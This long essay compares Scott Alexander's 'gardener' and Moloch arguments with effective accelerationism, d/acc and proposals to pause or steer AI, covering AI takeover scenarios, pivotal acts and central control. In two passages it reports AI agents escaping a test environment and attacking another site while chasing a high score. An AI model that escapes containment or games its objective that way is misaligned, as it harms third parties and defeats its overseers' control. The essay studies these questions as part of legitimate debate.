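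Alexander also cares how humanity disappears. He imagines astronomers detecting an alien fleet whose crews plan to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and presumably just as conscious. He thinks even those who welcome machine successors would agree that people should stop the fleet with a computer virus if they can. He explains in Astral Codex Ten that the aliens would be violating rights to life, liberty and property, which nobody loses by being less advanced.

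This adds a consideration missing from all four standards. Two histories could end with the same thriving machines, one after a massacre and the other after a long, voluntary decline in births. Alexander rates these histories differently, while anyone who looks only at the final state has to rate them equally, apart from the suffering on the way.

However, his condition doesn't cover the possibility that competition could remove people without anyone attacking them. The owners of machines could outbid human tenants and shopkeepers for land and electricity year after year, and every sale could be legal. Even the last people priced out would have suffered no theft or violence. To object to that, Alexander needs a stronger principle than a ban on force, such as a right to a livable share of the world's resources. Some accelerationists who agree with him about the aliens would reject such a right.

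### Comfort and competition

Permanent central control divides the camps more sharply. Alexander would welcome it if the controller were a gardener who shared human values. Verdon told Hsu he would rather die than let a world government take control of AI.

But the government Verdon described manipulates its citizens, attracts "parasitic" leaders, and falls so far behind in technology that an asteroid wipes everyone out. The thought experiment removes these forecasts by supposing that the rulers are honest, people live well, and someone is watching for asteroids. If Verdon would then accept the arrangement, his disagreement with Alexander is about what governments do with power. If he would still refuse, he must value freedom or growth above comfort and safety. His remark that such control is "no way to live" suggests he would refuse.

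Andreessen would probably refuse as well. In his manifesto he complains that a universal basic income would turn people into zoo animals, and he says people are meant to be useful and proud. Land still wants the world to break up into tiny rival states, so a single permanent ruler can hardly appeal to him.

Comfort wouldn't be enough for Alexander either. A controller that kept everybody fed and amused but let art and philosophy die would have failed by his standard. Whether he would call the future good depends on what the controller forbids. If people could write, argue, fall in love and found strange communities, and the controller stopped them only from starting wars or building dangerous machines, he would be pleased. Accelerationists who dislike control because it suffocates people might not mind that version very much, but those who think nobody should ever have the last word would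 mind it as much as any other kind of control.

The easiest case is a future in which humans prosper in open competition. Andreessen promises this future, and Verdon describes something similar, with long lives and settlements on Mars. Alexander already enjoys a version of it and would presumably be happy for it to go on forever, but he doesn't think it can. Only Land, who sees people as temporary hosts, has no strong reason to prefer it.

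The two camps mostly agree about prosperity under competition, and many of their members could agree about good successors and an empty economy. The clearest conflict of values between Alexander and the accelerationists who care about people is over whether anyone should be able to end competition permanently, even on good terms. Liberals and believers in strong government have long disagreed about this, and it has little to do with whether machines replace humans.

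### The will of the universe

The founders' appeal to physics offers a different kind of standard, because it would make growth good whatever anyone happened to want. In a post that Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes, Verdon contrasted people who claim to be building a god in the human image with his own side, which was building a conduit for "the thermodynamic god that created us". Set out in full, the argument has five steps:

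1. Physics makes matter more likely to take forms that capture free energy and turn it into entropy.
2. Larger and smarter civilizations capture more free energy than smaller and simpler ones.
3. The universe therefore has a tendency, or "will", toward such civilizations.
4. People ought to help the universe go where it tends to go.
5. People ought to speed up the growth of civilization and intelligence.

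The first step overstates what Jeremy England's work shows, since the heat a process gives off is only one of several things that affect how likely it is. The second is often true, although stars release far more energy than any civilization and have no intelligence. The third is harmless if "will" just means a tendency, like that of water to run downhill, rather than a desire.

The argument then depends on its fourth step, which physics can't establish. A process can be powerful, universal and very old without giving anyone a reason to help it. Carlsmith describes the mistake of thinking otherwise as moving from "might made it is" to "therefore it was ought". Gravity pulls buildings down, yet nobody thinks architects do wrong by keeping them up. Viruses that spread easily become common, and people still make vaccines against them.

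Carlsmith adds that the founders are wrong about what will win. As far as physicists can tell, the universe will end as waste heat, spread so thinly that nothing can use it. Over extremely long periods, random motion might occasionally assemble a few particles into something like a brain, called a Boltzmann brain, which would fall apart almost at once. Someone who wanted to side with the eventual winner should therefore support empty space and Boltzmann brains rather than rockets and data centers. Carlsmith jokes that technology is perhaps the fastest way to reach that state, because it turns energy into waste heat so well.

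The universe will run down whatever people do. A galactic civilization would produce a lot of entropy and then die, and the stars would burn out even if people lived quietly on one planet. Since no choice can defy the "will of the universe" in this sense, people can't use it to decide what to do.

A defender can answer that what matters is life, the rare kind of matter that uses energy to maintain and copy itself, and that entropy is only an unavoidable byproduct. On this reading, a virus that wiped out humanity would be bad, because humans have the best chance of carrying life to other planets. This is a much better position, but it starts from the value of life, which people can accept or reject on its own merits, and no longer depends on the universe's tendencies.

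Verdon's slogan "accelerate or die" suggests another repair. He told Hsu that growth will happen no matter what, and that people who refuse to join in will fade away. This turns the fourth step into advice that people who want a place in the future should help build it. The advice doesn't depend on a cosmic morality, and it may be good advice for a startup founder.

Accelerating is less clearly good advice for humanity, for a reason Verdon himself gives. He says that if people don't change, they become less fit and die out, but if they change very fast, they stop resembling what they were. Suppose a lineage of minds redesigns itself 500 times and keeps 99 percent of its remaining original traits each time. It ends up with about 0.7 percent of them. If it kept 99.9 percent each time, it would end up with about 61 percent. People who lose traits at the faster rate may have very successful descendants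 who are almost nothing like them. Whether that counts as surviving depends on which traits remain and on what people wanted to preserve.

### Pain as a signal

Verdon also argues against judging the future by how anyone feels. He told Hsu that pain signals danger to an animal, and that a painful breakup signals a fall in a person's chance of passing on their genes. Pleasure and pain are therefore rough estimates of how likely we are to persist, and they can mislead. People who pursue pleasure directly end up with slot machines, TikTok and drugs. He concludes that it would be better to aim at persistence itself, which he thinks physics can measure.

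This is a plausible account of why pain evolved, but it doesn't follow that pain matters only as a signal. Suppose a patient needs an operation that she is certain to survive and won't remember. She would learn nothing useful about her chances from the pain. If pain were bad only because it indicates danger, it would make no difference whether the surgeon used an anesthetic.

Verdon's other point, that physics contains no objective quantity called suffering, applies equally to progress and goodness. If something had to appear in the equations of physics to matter, capturing free energy couldn't be good either.

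Verdon's complaint about slot machines counts against people who want only to maximize pleasure, and some effective altruists come close to that view. Alexander doesn't hold it, at least in the Moloch essay, where he fears losing art, science, love and philosophy. His example of civilization wasting its talents was Las Vegas, so he and Verdon agree about slot machines.

### Values that came from selection

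The founders point out that humans would not exist if earlier species had not been free to change. The best reply to Alexander extends this point to his own values. Love, curiosity and the enjoyment of music exist because billions of years of competition produced creatures that had them. On this view, someone who treasures what competition has made so far has no grounds to distrust what it will make next.

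The reply is right about where these values came from. It would also be wrong to assume that new kinds of minds must be worse because they are different, as an ancient ape might have assumed about us.

A process can produce something wonderful without being likely to do it again. A man who gets rich by winning the lottery can be grateful to it and still have no reason to spend his winnings on tickets. Competition produced love in animals that raised helpless young and lived for years among the same companions. Minds that can copy themselves in minutes may have no childhood and no lasting companions. If love depended on those conditions, the fact that it evolved in animals is not evidence that competition will produce it in such minds.

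There is another reason to treat our approval of our own values as weak evidence that competition produces good ones. Any product of selection that can judge will tend to approve of what selection gave it. If competition had produced intelligent spiders that ate their mates, the spiders might well approve of the process that made them.

That argument creates a problem for Alexander. If humans would have approved of their values whatever those values were, it is hard to see why anyone should treat them as the standard for judging the universe. He can reply that he, like everyone else, can judge only by the values he has. This is true, and it explains why he opposes people with other values, but it does not show that they are mistaken.

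### Whether preferring humans is a bias

The charge of bias goes back to Elon Musk's 44th birthday celebration in 2015, where Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Musk replied that he was pro-human. According to the account Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement apparently ended their friendship.

The founders of e/acc misleadingly compare concern for the human form to geocentrism, the old belief that everything revolves around the Earth. Caring about people involves no claim that they are at the center of anything. Geocentrism was a claim about the positions of the planets, and when astronomers showed that it was false, nobody concluded that keeping the Earth habitable had become less important.

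Preferring humans just because they are biological would still be hard to defend, because what a mind is made of seems as irrelevant as skin color. Alexander mostly accepts this, since he would let machines inherit the future if his conditions were met. When he sides with humans against the alien fleet, he is objecting to people being killed. He points out that it would be odd to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out.

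Alexander's list may still be biased. He concedes that humans care about music because of accidents in how our brains developed, and a mind with no interest in music might have pleasures we can't imagine. Any species would presumably list the things it happens to value, so the more specific Alexander's conditions are, the more they favor minds like ours.

Few people in either camp would like the consequences of removing the bias entirely. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2025), Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong consider the possibility that, if moral standing depends on sentience, the interests of insects or AI systems might outweigh those of humans. If there were a trillion sentient AI systems, and each counted for a hundredth as much as a person, together they would count for as much as 10 billion people, which is more than are now alive. An impartial judge who valued conscious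 flourishing in any form would then have to side with the AI systems when their interests conflicted with ours.

Hoel's axiom avoids this result, since it gives no weight to a future that we wouldn't recognize as human. He argues that our moral judgments stop making sense in such a future. Killing a person is terrible, but it is unclear what it would mean to murder a digital mind that can make endless copies of itself. This is a good reason to be careful about creating such minds, but not to think that nothing could go well or badly for them.

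Verdon offers a different explanation of why people prefer humans. He told Hsu that genes and ideas "compete for persistence", so we evolved to want our own kind to continue, and that we should take a less partial view. He may be right about the cause. But if a preference is suspect because selection favored it, accelerationists' preference for growth is at least as suspect. By Verdon's own account, selection favors growth more strongly than anything else, and accelerationists have an evolutionary advantage because they embrace it.

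Carlsmith makes a version of the charge against people who fear AI. They accuse the paper-clip maximizer of greedily wanting to rule the universe, yet Alexander cheerfully admits that he would like humans, or something friendly to them, to rule it. In the theory of AI that many of them accept, almost any sufficiently intelligent agent would seek power. So they can't complain that the machine wants too much, only that it wants the wrong things, and "wrong" may just mean "not ours". Carlsmith sympathizes with much of this outlook, but he thinks it should make people uneasy. Part of the remedy is to notice that the theory omits the limits good people place on how they pursue power, even for good ends. One can prefer agents who accept such limits without favoring one's own species.

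The conflict might be smaller in practice than in theory. Alexander cites a compromise suggested by Bostrom: even someone who thought other minds would make better use of the universe could give them nearly all of it and keep one galaxy for people. If the other minds got 99.99999 percent, humanity would have a ten-millionth, which is far more than it has now. An accelerationist who values intelligence would lose almost nothing by agreeing. Alexander's objection is that competition provides no way to make such an agreement. In his example, rats racing to fill an island don't leave part of it for the artists among them. Someone would have to make the bargain and be strong enough to enforce it.

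## Whether anyone can or should steer the process

A power able to enforce such a bargain could also enforce something much worse, so people who agree about how competition works and what makes a future good can still disagree about whether anyone should control competition. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, disagrees with Alexander in this way. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), he calls Alexander one of his top five heroes since his teens and Alexander's moral essays a cornerstone of his own philosophy, but he objects to Alexander's willingness to let the more safety-minded AI companies race ahead of the rest.

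Suppose two people agree on what a good outcome would be, and both think open competition has a 40 percent chance of producing one. They disagree about what power does to whoever holds it. If one therefore thinks a single controller would have a 60 percent chance of producing a good outcome and the other thinks 20 percent, only the first should want a controller.

### Why Alexander wants a gardener

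Alexander comes to the gardener after rejecting a more modest plan. The blogger Warg Franklin argued that capitalism, war, evolution and the spread of catchy ideas wear away human values, and he wanted a society that would protect itself from them. Alexander praises the diagnosis but thinks such a walled garden would fail. It might keep out dangerous ideas, make business serve people, and refuse to build bioweapons or strong AI, but everyone outside would carry on as before. The garden could then lose to foreign armies, companies, diseases or ideas unless it gave up its restraint to keep pace or spent more and more on its wall.

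The cost of the wall can grow quickly. Suppose the garden and its rivals start with economies of equal size, but the rivals grow by 5 percent a year and the garden by 3. To stay safe, the garden must spend as much on defense as 5 percent of its rivals' output. At first that is 5 percent of its own output. After about 120 years it is half, and after about 156 years it is everything the garden produces. If better technology made defense ten times cheaper, the garden would last about 120 years longer, but it would be permanently safe only if its growth rate caught up with its rivals'.

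Alexander concludes that only a gardener "over the entire universe" will do, because a power that rules everything has no rivals. In 2014 he thought AI made this achievable, because a single system might improve itself fast enough to leave every rival behind. He expected disaster if several systems improved that fast at the same time. His solution therefore needs one project to get far ahead of the others and to have the right values when it does.

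The argument about walls supports a weaker conclusion than Alexander's. It shows that a limit on competition must cover every serious competitor, but not that the power enforcing the limit must control everything else they do. Bostrom's "singleton", as Carlsmith explains it, is any world order coordinated enough to avoid these traps. A federation that enforced a few common rules, like the central government in Alexander's own archipelago, might qualify.

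### Rulers who still compete

Alexander considers monarchy as a way out of traps within a country. He calls a monarch an "unincentivized incentivizer", someone who has already won every competition and can change other people's incentives without being subject to any himself. Alexander admits that the country then depends on the whims of one person, who might rule as badly as Caligula.

Several readers of the essay replied that no monarch has won every competition. A king needs generals and officials, who may decide to back someone else. One reader, citing *The Dictator's Handbook*, argued that dictators and elected leaders both have to satisfy supporters, and differ mainly in how many. A ruler with $1 billion to spend can pay 100 generals and officials $10 million each. Split among 10 million voters, the same money is $100 each, and a leader may win more votes by building roads and clinics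 they can all use. So a ruler who depends on few people has a reason to bribe them at everyone else's expense, and has to worry that a rival would offer them more.

A superintelligent gardener could escape this trap because it would not need generals. But nobody could remove such a gardener, because it would lack the dependence that makes kings bribe their courts and also gives other people a way to bring them down.

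The gardener would still have to prevent competition among its own parts. In cancer, one of Alexander's fourteen traps, some cells multiply and harm the body even though they share nearly all their genes with the other cells and an immune system polices them. A gardener running countless copies of itself across a galaxy would permanently need a safeguard more reliable than an immune system.

### The risk of tyranny

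Alexander describes the choice between central authority and none as a hard trade-off. Carlsmith reads him as siding with central authority by the end of his essay, where he "will risk Stalin, at least substantially". Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky often does the same. Yudkowsky believes that humanity's only hope is for someone to use AI to perform a "pivotal act", which would stop everyone else from building AI that destroys the world. His example, which he says he does not advocate, is burning all the GPUs, the chips that run AI. Carlsmith asks what else a group with that power could do. If it could destroy the chips of every company and army on Earth, it could probably overrule any government too.

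He does not try to settle which risks of tyranny are worth taking. Bostrom defines a "vulnerable world" as one in which some technology will cause a catastrophe unless civilization gives up its present half-anarchic condition. Refusing all strong authority in such a world would, by definition, be fatal. Nobody has answered the factual question of whether we live in one.

Carlsmith is more interested in how easily people who distrust nature and competition come to trust themselves with total control. Planned economies and rationally designed cities have often gone badly. Those who want a gardener can reply that the planners were ignorant and weak, and that a superintelligence would be neither. But this reply weakens an ordinary reason for sharing power, which is that someone else may be wiser, as when a person wants Lincoln to be president. If whoever took power could use AI to become as wise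 as Lincoln, only their values would still differ, and people usually trust their own values most. Carlsmith worries that this abstract way of thinking makes it harder to see what people learned in the twentieth century about pluralism, individual rights, and checks and balances.

Agents also differ in how much they would gain by ruling alone. Suppose three groups could split the future's resources equally, or one of them could fight for an even chance of getting everything or nothing. If value is proportional to resources, fighting is worth 0.50 to that group and sharing only 0.33. If value rises with the square root of resources, so that four times as much is only twice as good, sharing is worth 0.58 while fighting is still worth 0.50. People or machines that value resources in this second way have a selfish reason to accept checks and balances. Alexander's gardener is more necessary if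 most competitors value resources in the first way, like the locusts who want only to grow.

### The accelerationist case against control

The founders of e/acc oppose central control mainly because they think it doesn't work. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, they complain that officials rely on crude models, in which an effect is proportional to its cause or follows a simple curve. Civilization is chaotic, so small errors grow. If an official's measurement is off by one part in a million and the error doubles every month, then in 20 months the error will be as large as the thing measured. Measuring a thousand times more accurately would delay this by only ten months.

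Officials also lack information, because reports lose detail on their way up a hierarchy. If each of five levels passes on 90 percent of what matters, the top receives about 59 percent. The founders don't think total surveillance would solve this, since rulers would still have to reduce what they saw to models a human can understand. Rulers also tend to suppress variety because it makes society harder to manage. The founders expect a system without variety to eventually fall behind an adaptive one.

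They also object that a hierarchy is very vulnerable to corruption at the top. If any government has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt, a single world government has a 10 percent chance of putting everyone under corrupt rule, whereas about ten of 100 independent governments would be corrupt at any time. The average person's risk is the same either way, but with 100 governments the victims have somewhere to flee and good examples to copy.

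The comparison reverses if one failure is enough to kill everyone. If each government has a 1 percent chance of releasing a virus that would kill everyone, the danger is 1 percent with one government and 63 percent with a hundred (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). People who share all their values and all the founders' views about chaos can therefore disagree about how many hands advanced AI should be in. Those who think of it as a tool for corrupt rulers will want it in many hands, while those who think of it as a virus will want it in few.

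A superintelligent gardener would avoid some of the founders' objections. It would not need models that humans can understand, and it could gather information directly instead of waiting for reports. But the objection about corruption would become stronger, since nobody could correct a gardener whose values were slightly wrong.

### Rules and plans

Most of these objections apply to detailed planning. A planner who decides how many washing machines a country needs has to forecast incomes, tastes and the price of steel. But a court that punishes fraud only needs to know whether a seller lied to a buyer, and the buyer brings the evidence. The court doesn't have to predict the economy, so the fact that the economy is chaotic isn't an objection to laws against fraud.

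Yet a law against fraud steers competition a good deal. In the earlier example of fast-growing firms that deceive their customers, it would slow those firms without slowing honest ones, so winning would depend more on serving people. The law removes some variance by forbidding one way of doing business, but it probably adds more elsewhere, because people are more willing to buy from an unfamiliar firm if they can sue it. Markets also need an authority to enforce property and contracts before anyone can sell land or borrow from strangers. The founders object to "over-regulating", not to law itself, and they hope that software can do the work of law in network states.

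Many proposals for AI require more foresight than a law against fraud but less than a plan for washing machines. Requiring companies to report accidents takes little foresight. Licensing each new AI model takes much more, because an official has to judge how dangerous it is before the public has used it. The founders' doubts about crude models are a serious objection to licensing. Their case is a good reason to prefer simple, general rules, but not a good reason to have no rules.

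Verdon seems to accept some rules in principle. *my thoughts on the beff jezos connor leahy debate*, a viewer's account, paraphrases him as agreeing with Connor Leahy, a co-founder of an AI safety company, that people should make policy and improve institutions, but thinking it was "far too early". Leahy asked when the right time would be and how anyone would know. The viewer thought Leahy's argument was terrible and suggested reassessing as technology progresses. For example, the viewer wrote, if an AI trained to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft hacked its computer instead, people would probably need to slow down.

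OpenAI's agents did something fairly similar in July 2026, when they escaped from a test environment and attacked another company's site. Leahy's question was a good one, because people who want to wait for evidence need to say beforehand what evidence would end the wait. Otherwise, each new incident can seem like another reason to keep waiting.

### Whether the process can be slowed

If Verdon is right that growth will happen no matter what, and its speed is also fixed, then nobody can change the course of competition by praising it, blaming it, or founding a movement to accelerate it. But the *Notes* call on people to help the process accelerate and not to slow it down. If people can speed it up, they can presumably slow it down too, if only by stopping whatever they did to speed it up.

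The founders could answer that the outcome is fixed and only its timing can change. That position is consistent, but the timing could matter a great deal. In *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a podcast from Andreessen's firm, a16z, Buterin and Verdon debated whether anyone can or should steer AI progress. According to Coinlive, Buterin said that AGI would be safer if it took eight years to arrive instead of four. He thought a four-year delay was worthwhile but a four-hundred-year delay was unacceptable.

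A rough calculation shows how someone could hold both opinions. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a four-year delay would result in 24 million preventable deaths, about 0.3 percent of the 8 billion people alive. The delay would still save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.3 percentage points. A 400-year delay would result in 2.4 billion preventable deaths and would have to lower that chance by more than 30 points. Andreessen is right that delay can cause deaths, but moving too fast can also cause them. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for a short delay.

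Buterin doubted, with some reason, that humanity can choose the slower path. One company can speed up progress by itself, but slowing it takes nearly all the leading companies. Suppose three companies are on course to reach AGI in 24, 26 and 30 months. If the leader doubles its speed, AGI arrives 12 months sooner. If the leader stops, AGI arrives only 2 months later. A longer delay is possible, but the other companies would have to slow down too.

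A single company might still get the others to follow. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that a leading developer stop its research on new capabilities, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody else stops. In Irving's example, a leader that tried this for two months would lose its lead but stay competitive. But it would be hard to know what the others will do. Irving points out that a promise to pause only if rivals do isn't strictly easier to obtain than a pause, because it requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence, which companies seldom do.

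A law could bind all the companies at once. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" on what AI legislation should include. The proposal suggests that Amodei thinks slowing the process is at least possible, though it doesn't show that such a law would pass or work, especially across borders.

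### Defensive acceleration

People can also try to change the direction of technology without changing its speed. Buterin (2023) argued for this in *My techno-optimism*, a month after Andreessen's manifesto appeared. He shares Andreessen's hope for a much brighter future, but he thinks some technologies improve the world far more reliably than others. Since companies seeking profit won't automatically find the right ones, he wants "active human intention" to guide the choice. He called his position d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive, or perhaps decentralized or differential (quoted in Unchained).

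The clearest examples are in disease prevention. Systems that disinfect indoor air, vaccines that researchers can adapt quickly to a new virus, and nasal sprays that block transmission would all make a pandemic less dangerous without creating an obvious new threat. Buterin also wants to avoid putting a gardener in charge. Unchained quotes him objecting to plans that depend on "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" and hoping they use it wisely.

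Defensive technology partly answers the argument that walled gardens can't last. If defense is cheap enough, a community can survive beside stronger rivals, and nobody has to rule them all. But in the example of the two economies, cheaper defense made the garden last only 120 years longer. It also doesn't protect people whose rivals outbid them for land instead of attacking.

Defensive technologies also need funding. A landlord might spend $100,000 on cleaning a building's air and prevent $150,000 in harm from illness, mostly among visitors who pay him nothing for it. He would lose money even though the system was worth more than it cost. If such technologies aren't profitable, governments or donors must choose and fund them, so d/acc already involves a modest amount of steering.

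Buterin's dispute with Alexander in November 2026 was about a less modest kind of steering. Alexander had criticized SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), the idea that people who think their AI company is building something that could end the world should quit and warn the public. He wanted to preserve an alternative, "plan C". As Buterin summarizes it, the companies most concerned with alignment widen their lead, pause together when AI is about to become dangerously capable, work on making one system safe, and release it just before their rivals catch up. These companies would not rule the universe as the gardener would, but both proposals rely on the hope that those who get ahead will be good.

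Buterin asks what happens if everyone reasons like this. He reminds Alexander of his older essay, which argued that violence works equally well for good and bad people, while logical debate works better for people who are right. A race for a decisive lead is like violence in this respect, because a reckless company sure of its own virtue can run it just as fast. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he warns that if several laboratories followed such a plan, each would regard the others as dangerous and they would end up in an arms race. He holds all this with only "medium confidence".

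Alexander replied that he also prefers a bargain. His first choice, in a passage quoted by Pace (2026) in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, is a mutual pause that includes governments. His second is a pause among the companies most concerned with alignment, though he accepts that they might fail to agree on one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, criticizes him sharply but thinks the practical differences are smaller than they first appear, because Alexander still supports a global pause. The remaining dispute is mostly about what a careful company should do without such an agreement.

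According to EconoTimes, Buterin proposes public access to models, distributed defenses, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders, instead of relying on one company's lead. The danger of public access is that attackers get new abilities on the same day as defenders. In early December 2026, the US government and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, after advances in code-breaking and cybersecurity. Reporting this, Mowshowitz warned that some of AI's future discoveries could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead. A lead gives its owner time to help others repair their systems, which is a defensive use of concentrated power, but Buterin doesn't want to rely on it because the owner could also use that time to break into those systems.

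Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that there is a stable position between these two. He asks how far the AI companies are in effect planning for their own AIs to take over the world for good reasons, which is close to Alexander's gardener. He thinks the companies mostly know that people don't want this, but that they have nothing better to offer. Except for not building superintelligent AI, every alternative he has seen looks to him at least as bad or likely to fall apart. If he is right, d/acc can work only until someone builds a superintelligent AI, so Buterin needs the pause as much as Alexander does.

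## What follows for debate between the camps

Buterin and Alexander know what they disagree about, but Yudkowsky wasn't sure that he and Guillaume Verdon had anything to debate. In December 2023, when several people were trying to arrange debates with Verdon, Yudkowsky wrote that the two of them didn't seem to disagree about which actions would cause which outcomes. They expected the same future, but Yudkowsky thought it was terrible and Verdon thought it was good.

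This applies the strong form of the agreement claim to Yudkowsky and Verdon. A reader soon pointed to a problem with it. The founders of e/acc predict that conscious minds will outcompete zombies, and the reader called this prediction a central crux, meaning that the rest of the disagreement depends on it. Yudkowsky and Verdon would never have reached it if they had argued only about values.

### Facts, values and control

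People who disagree about a fact can write down their forecasts before the evidence arrives. Suppose one person expects machines to replace most workers and gives an 80 percent chance that labor's share of American output will be below 50 percent in 2036. Another expects technology to keep creating work and gives this a 10 percent chance. A listener who at first finds them equally credible should be about 89 percent confident in the first person's view if the share falls that far, and about 82 percent confident in the second's if it doesn't. But if both had predicted only that the economy would be larger in 2036, the listener would learn nothing about who was right from seeing it grow.

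It also helps to say in advance what would change your mind. Another reader of Yudkowsky's remark endorsed, with caveats, a model statement of this kind, in which the speaker predicts that AIs of almost any design will care about other sentient minds and says they would back off if convinced otherwise. Experiments on AI systems can count for or against a position like that, but not against the bare claim that acceleration is good.

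If two people would still disagree after learning everything about an outcome, they can argue from cases. The economy with nobody in it is a hard case for someone who measures progress by captured energy, and a galaxy of happy minds with no interest in music is a hard case for Alexander. These arguments work on people who want their judgments to be consistent, but both people can end up consistent and still disagree.

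At that point the two sides can bargain, which is easiest when each cares a lot about something the other doesn't much mind granting. A person who mostly wants cures for diseases and a person who mostly fears losing control of AI might agree to approve new drugs faster and train the most general AI systems more slowly, without either changing the other's mind.

People who disagree about control usually need to argue about both forecasts and values. They need to forecast, for example, whether an international AI agency would become corrupt. But even people who agree on the probabilities can disagree about whether to accept a small chance of tyranny to avoid a small chance of extinction.

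### Two recorded conversations

The AI entrepreneur Nathan Labenz argued with Verdon and Bayeslord, who were both still anonymous, in *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate*, a March 2023 episode of the podcast Moment of Zen. The speakers talked for more than two hours, reached the case for AI safety after 66 minutes, and spent about 18 minutes on it.

Some of the topics combined two questions. One was whether people are now in the position of the Neanderthals before modern humans. This involves both a forecast about whether we will lose to our successors and a value judgment about whether that would be bad, so two people could both answer "yes" and still be completely opposed. Another was whether society will botch AI as it botched nuclear technology. An accelerationist may agree because frightened governments failed to build nuclear power stations, while a safety advocate may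 agree because governments built nuclear bombs.

Steve Hsu interviewed Verdon at the 2026 Manifest conference in Berkeley for a documentary called *Machine God*. Hsu sympathizes with Verdon and had to raise the other side's objections himself, so nobody in the room had much reason to press them. The table sorts Verdon's main claims.

| Verdon's claim | Kind | What could help settle it |
|---|---|---|
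| Dwelling on AI doom makes it more likely | Fact | Training similar models with and without stories of AI takeover, then comparing their behavior |
| Today's AIs have little or no interest in their own survival | Fact | Giving agents tasks that end with their own shutdown |
| Preventing the worst outcomes also prevents the best | Fact | Comparing industries that limit disasters in different ways |
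| Captured energy measures progress better than happiness does | Value | Cases such as the economy with nobody in it |
| Spreading AI widely is the best protection against domination | Control | Evidence on whether new AI abilities help attackers or defenders more |
| Death would be better than a world government that controls AI | Control | Asking whether he would accept an honest one |

The claim about survival shows why sorting isn't enough. The OpenAI agents that escaped from a test environment in July 2026 were trying to get a high score, so they are little evidence that AIs want to survive. But they do show that an AI can cause serious trouble without wanting to survive. Verdon could therefore be right that AIs don't want to survive and still be wrong to find that reassuring.

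Hsu and Verdon talked past each other most clearly after Hsu described a person so attached to humanity that nothing could make up for its disappearance. Verdon explained why evolution would produce such a preference, moved on to machine consciousness and the growth of complexity, and then asked what the question had been. Hsu instead asked how we should think about how useful a silicon mind is to us, and Verdon described how markets align the interests of different minds. When Hsu later returned to people who would veto any future without humans, Verdon replied that those who don't accelerate die out.

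All of Verdon's answers could be true, and someone could accept them all and still want humanity to continue just as much. He came closest to answering when he listed several possible futures, including one with machines that have no connection to humans, and said he was "at peace with all these paths happening". That is at least a judgment a critic can disagree with.

Hsu and Verdon came closer to a real argument when they discussed variance. Hsu suggested that people worried about AI would welcome as much variety as possible if they could reduce the risk of it going very badly for humans. Verdon answered that "you can't make that trade", because disruptive inventions come from the same extremes. His example of useful variance was San Francisco's startups, but their investors make this trade. Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of 100 startups. Ninety-nine fail and one returns $200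 million, so the fund doubles its money. If one of the failures had also left the fund owing $300 million in damages, the fund would have lost $200 million overall. Investors can fund wild experiments because the law normally limits their losses to what they put in. Hsu didn't ask whether AI developers could work under a similar limit, which is a factual question.

Verdon also replaced a political question with a factual one. Hsu said many people distrust world government and would not tolerate anyone deciding which technologies they may build. Verdon said the real disagreement was whether free markets discover technologies better than a central authority. A person could agree with him that markets do and still accept slower discovery in exchange for safety.

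How much hardware a dangerous AI system needs does matter here, though. Verdon and Hsu assume that controlling AI would mean policing "every ounce of compute" and every person in a basement. If a dangerous system needs 100,000 specialized chips and its own power station, inspectors could find it without monitoring individuals. If a few gaming computers are enough, Verdon is right about what control would require.

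### Bostrom's bargain

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggests the most ambitious compromise over values. Even if the morally best use of the universe were to turn all of it, including us, into matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible, he would be inclined to keep the Milky Way for people. That would leave about a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure. Alexander quotes the passage in answer to people who want a superior intelligence to crush us for its own higher good.

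If value is proportional to resources, the other side would lose only a hundred-billionth of the total by giving up one galaxy in a hundred billion. If a war with humanity would waste even a millionth of the universe, they would lose 100,000 times as much by fighting. Alexander calls the deal a "99.99999% victory" for the other side, which understates how good it is for them, because that percentage would leave people about 10,000 galaxies and Bostrom asks for one.

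A strict maximizer could still refuse the bargain, since one galaxy has room for an enormous number of happy minds. But most people who say they value intelligence or pleasure above humanity would probably struggle to defend refusing. The bargain also suits the person Hsu described, who wants humanity to continue and doesn't need it to own everything. Verdon expects ordinary humans, hybrids and pure machines all to exist, so he has little reason to object.

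Alexander objected that such a deal can't hold under unrestrained competition, just as cancer cells don't spare the lungs even though the body needs oxygen. Each competitor can promise only for itself. If a thousand independent civilizations promise to leave the Milky Way alone, and each has a 99.9 percent chance of keeping its word for a million years, the chance that they all keep it is only about 37 percent. The same risk applies again over the next million years.

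The largest civilizations would be the least tempted to take our galaxy. One that held a hundred million galaxies would expand its territory by only a hundred-millionth, while a neighbor with a single galaxy would double its own. So the deal's safety depends on the restraint of the most tempted neighbor, however generous the largest powers are.

The deal therefore needs enforcement, though not necessarily a gardener over the entire universe. The large civilizations could jointly punish anyone who broke it, or defense could take so few resources that people could protect one galaxy alone, as Hanson's model of space settlement suggests they might. People would also have to make the deal while they still had something to offer. An accelerationist who accepts all this has conceded that some rules should outlast competition, and can then argue with Alexander about who should enforce them.

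### What the names do

A name like Moloch helps people notice that a scientist who spends months on grant applications and a farmer who switches off his filter are in the same kind of trap. They can then look for an agreement they could enforce instead of someone to blame.

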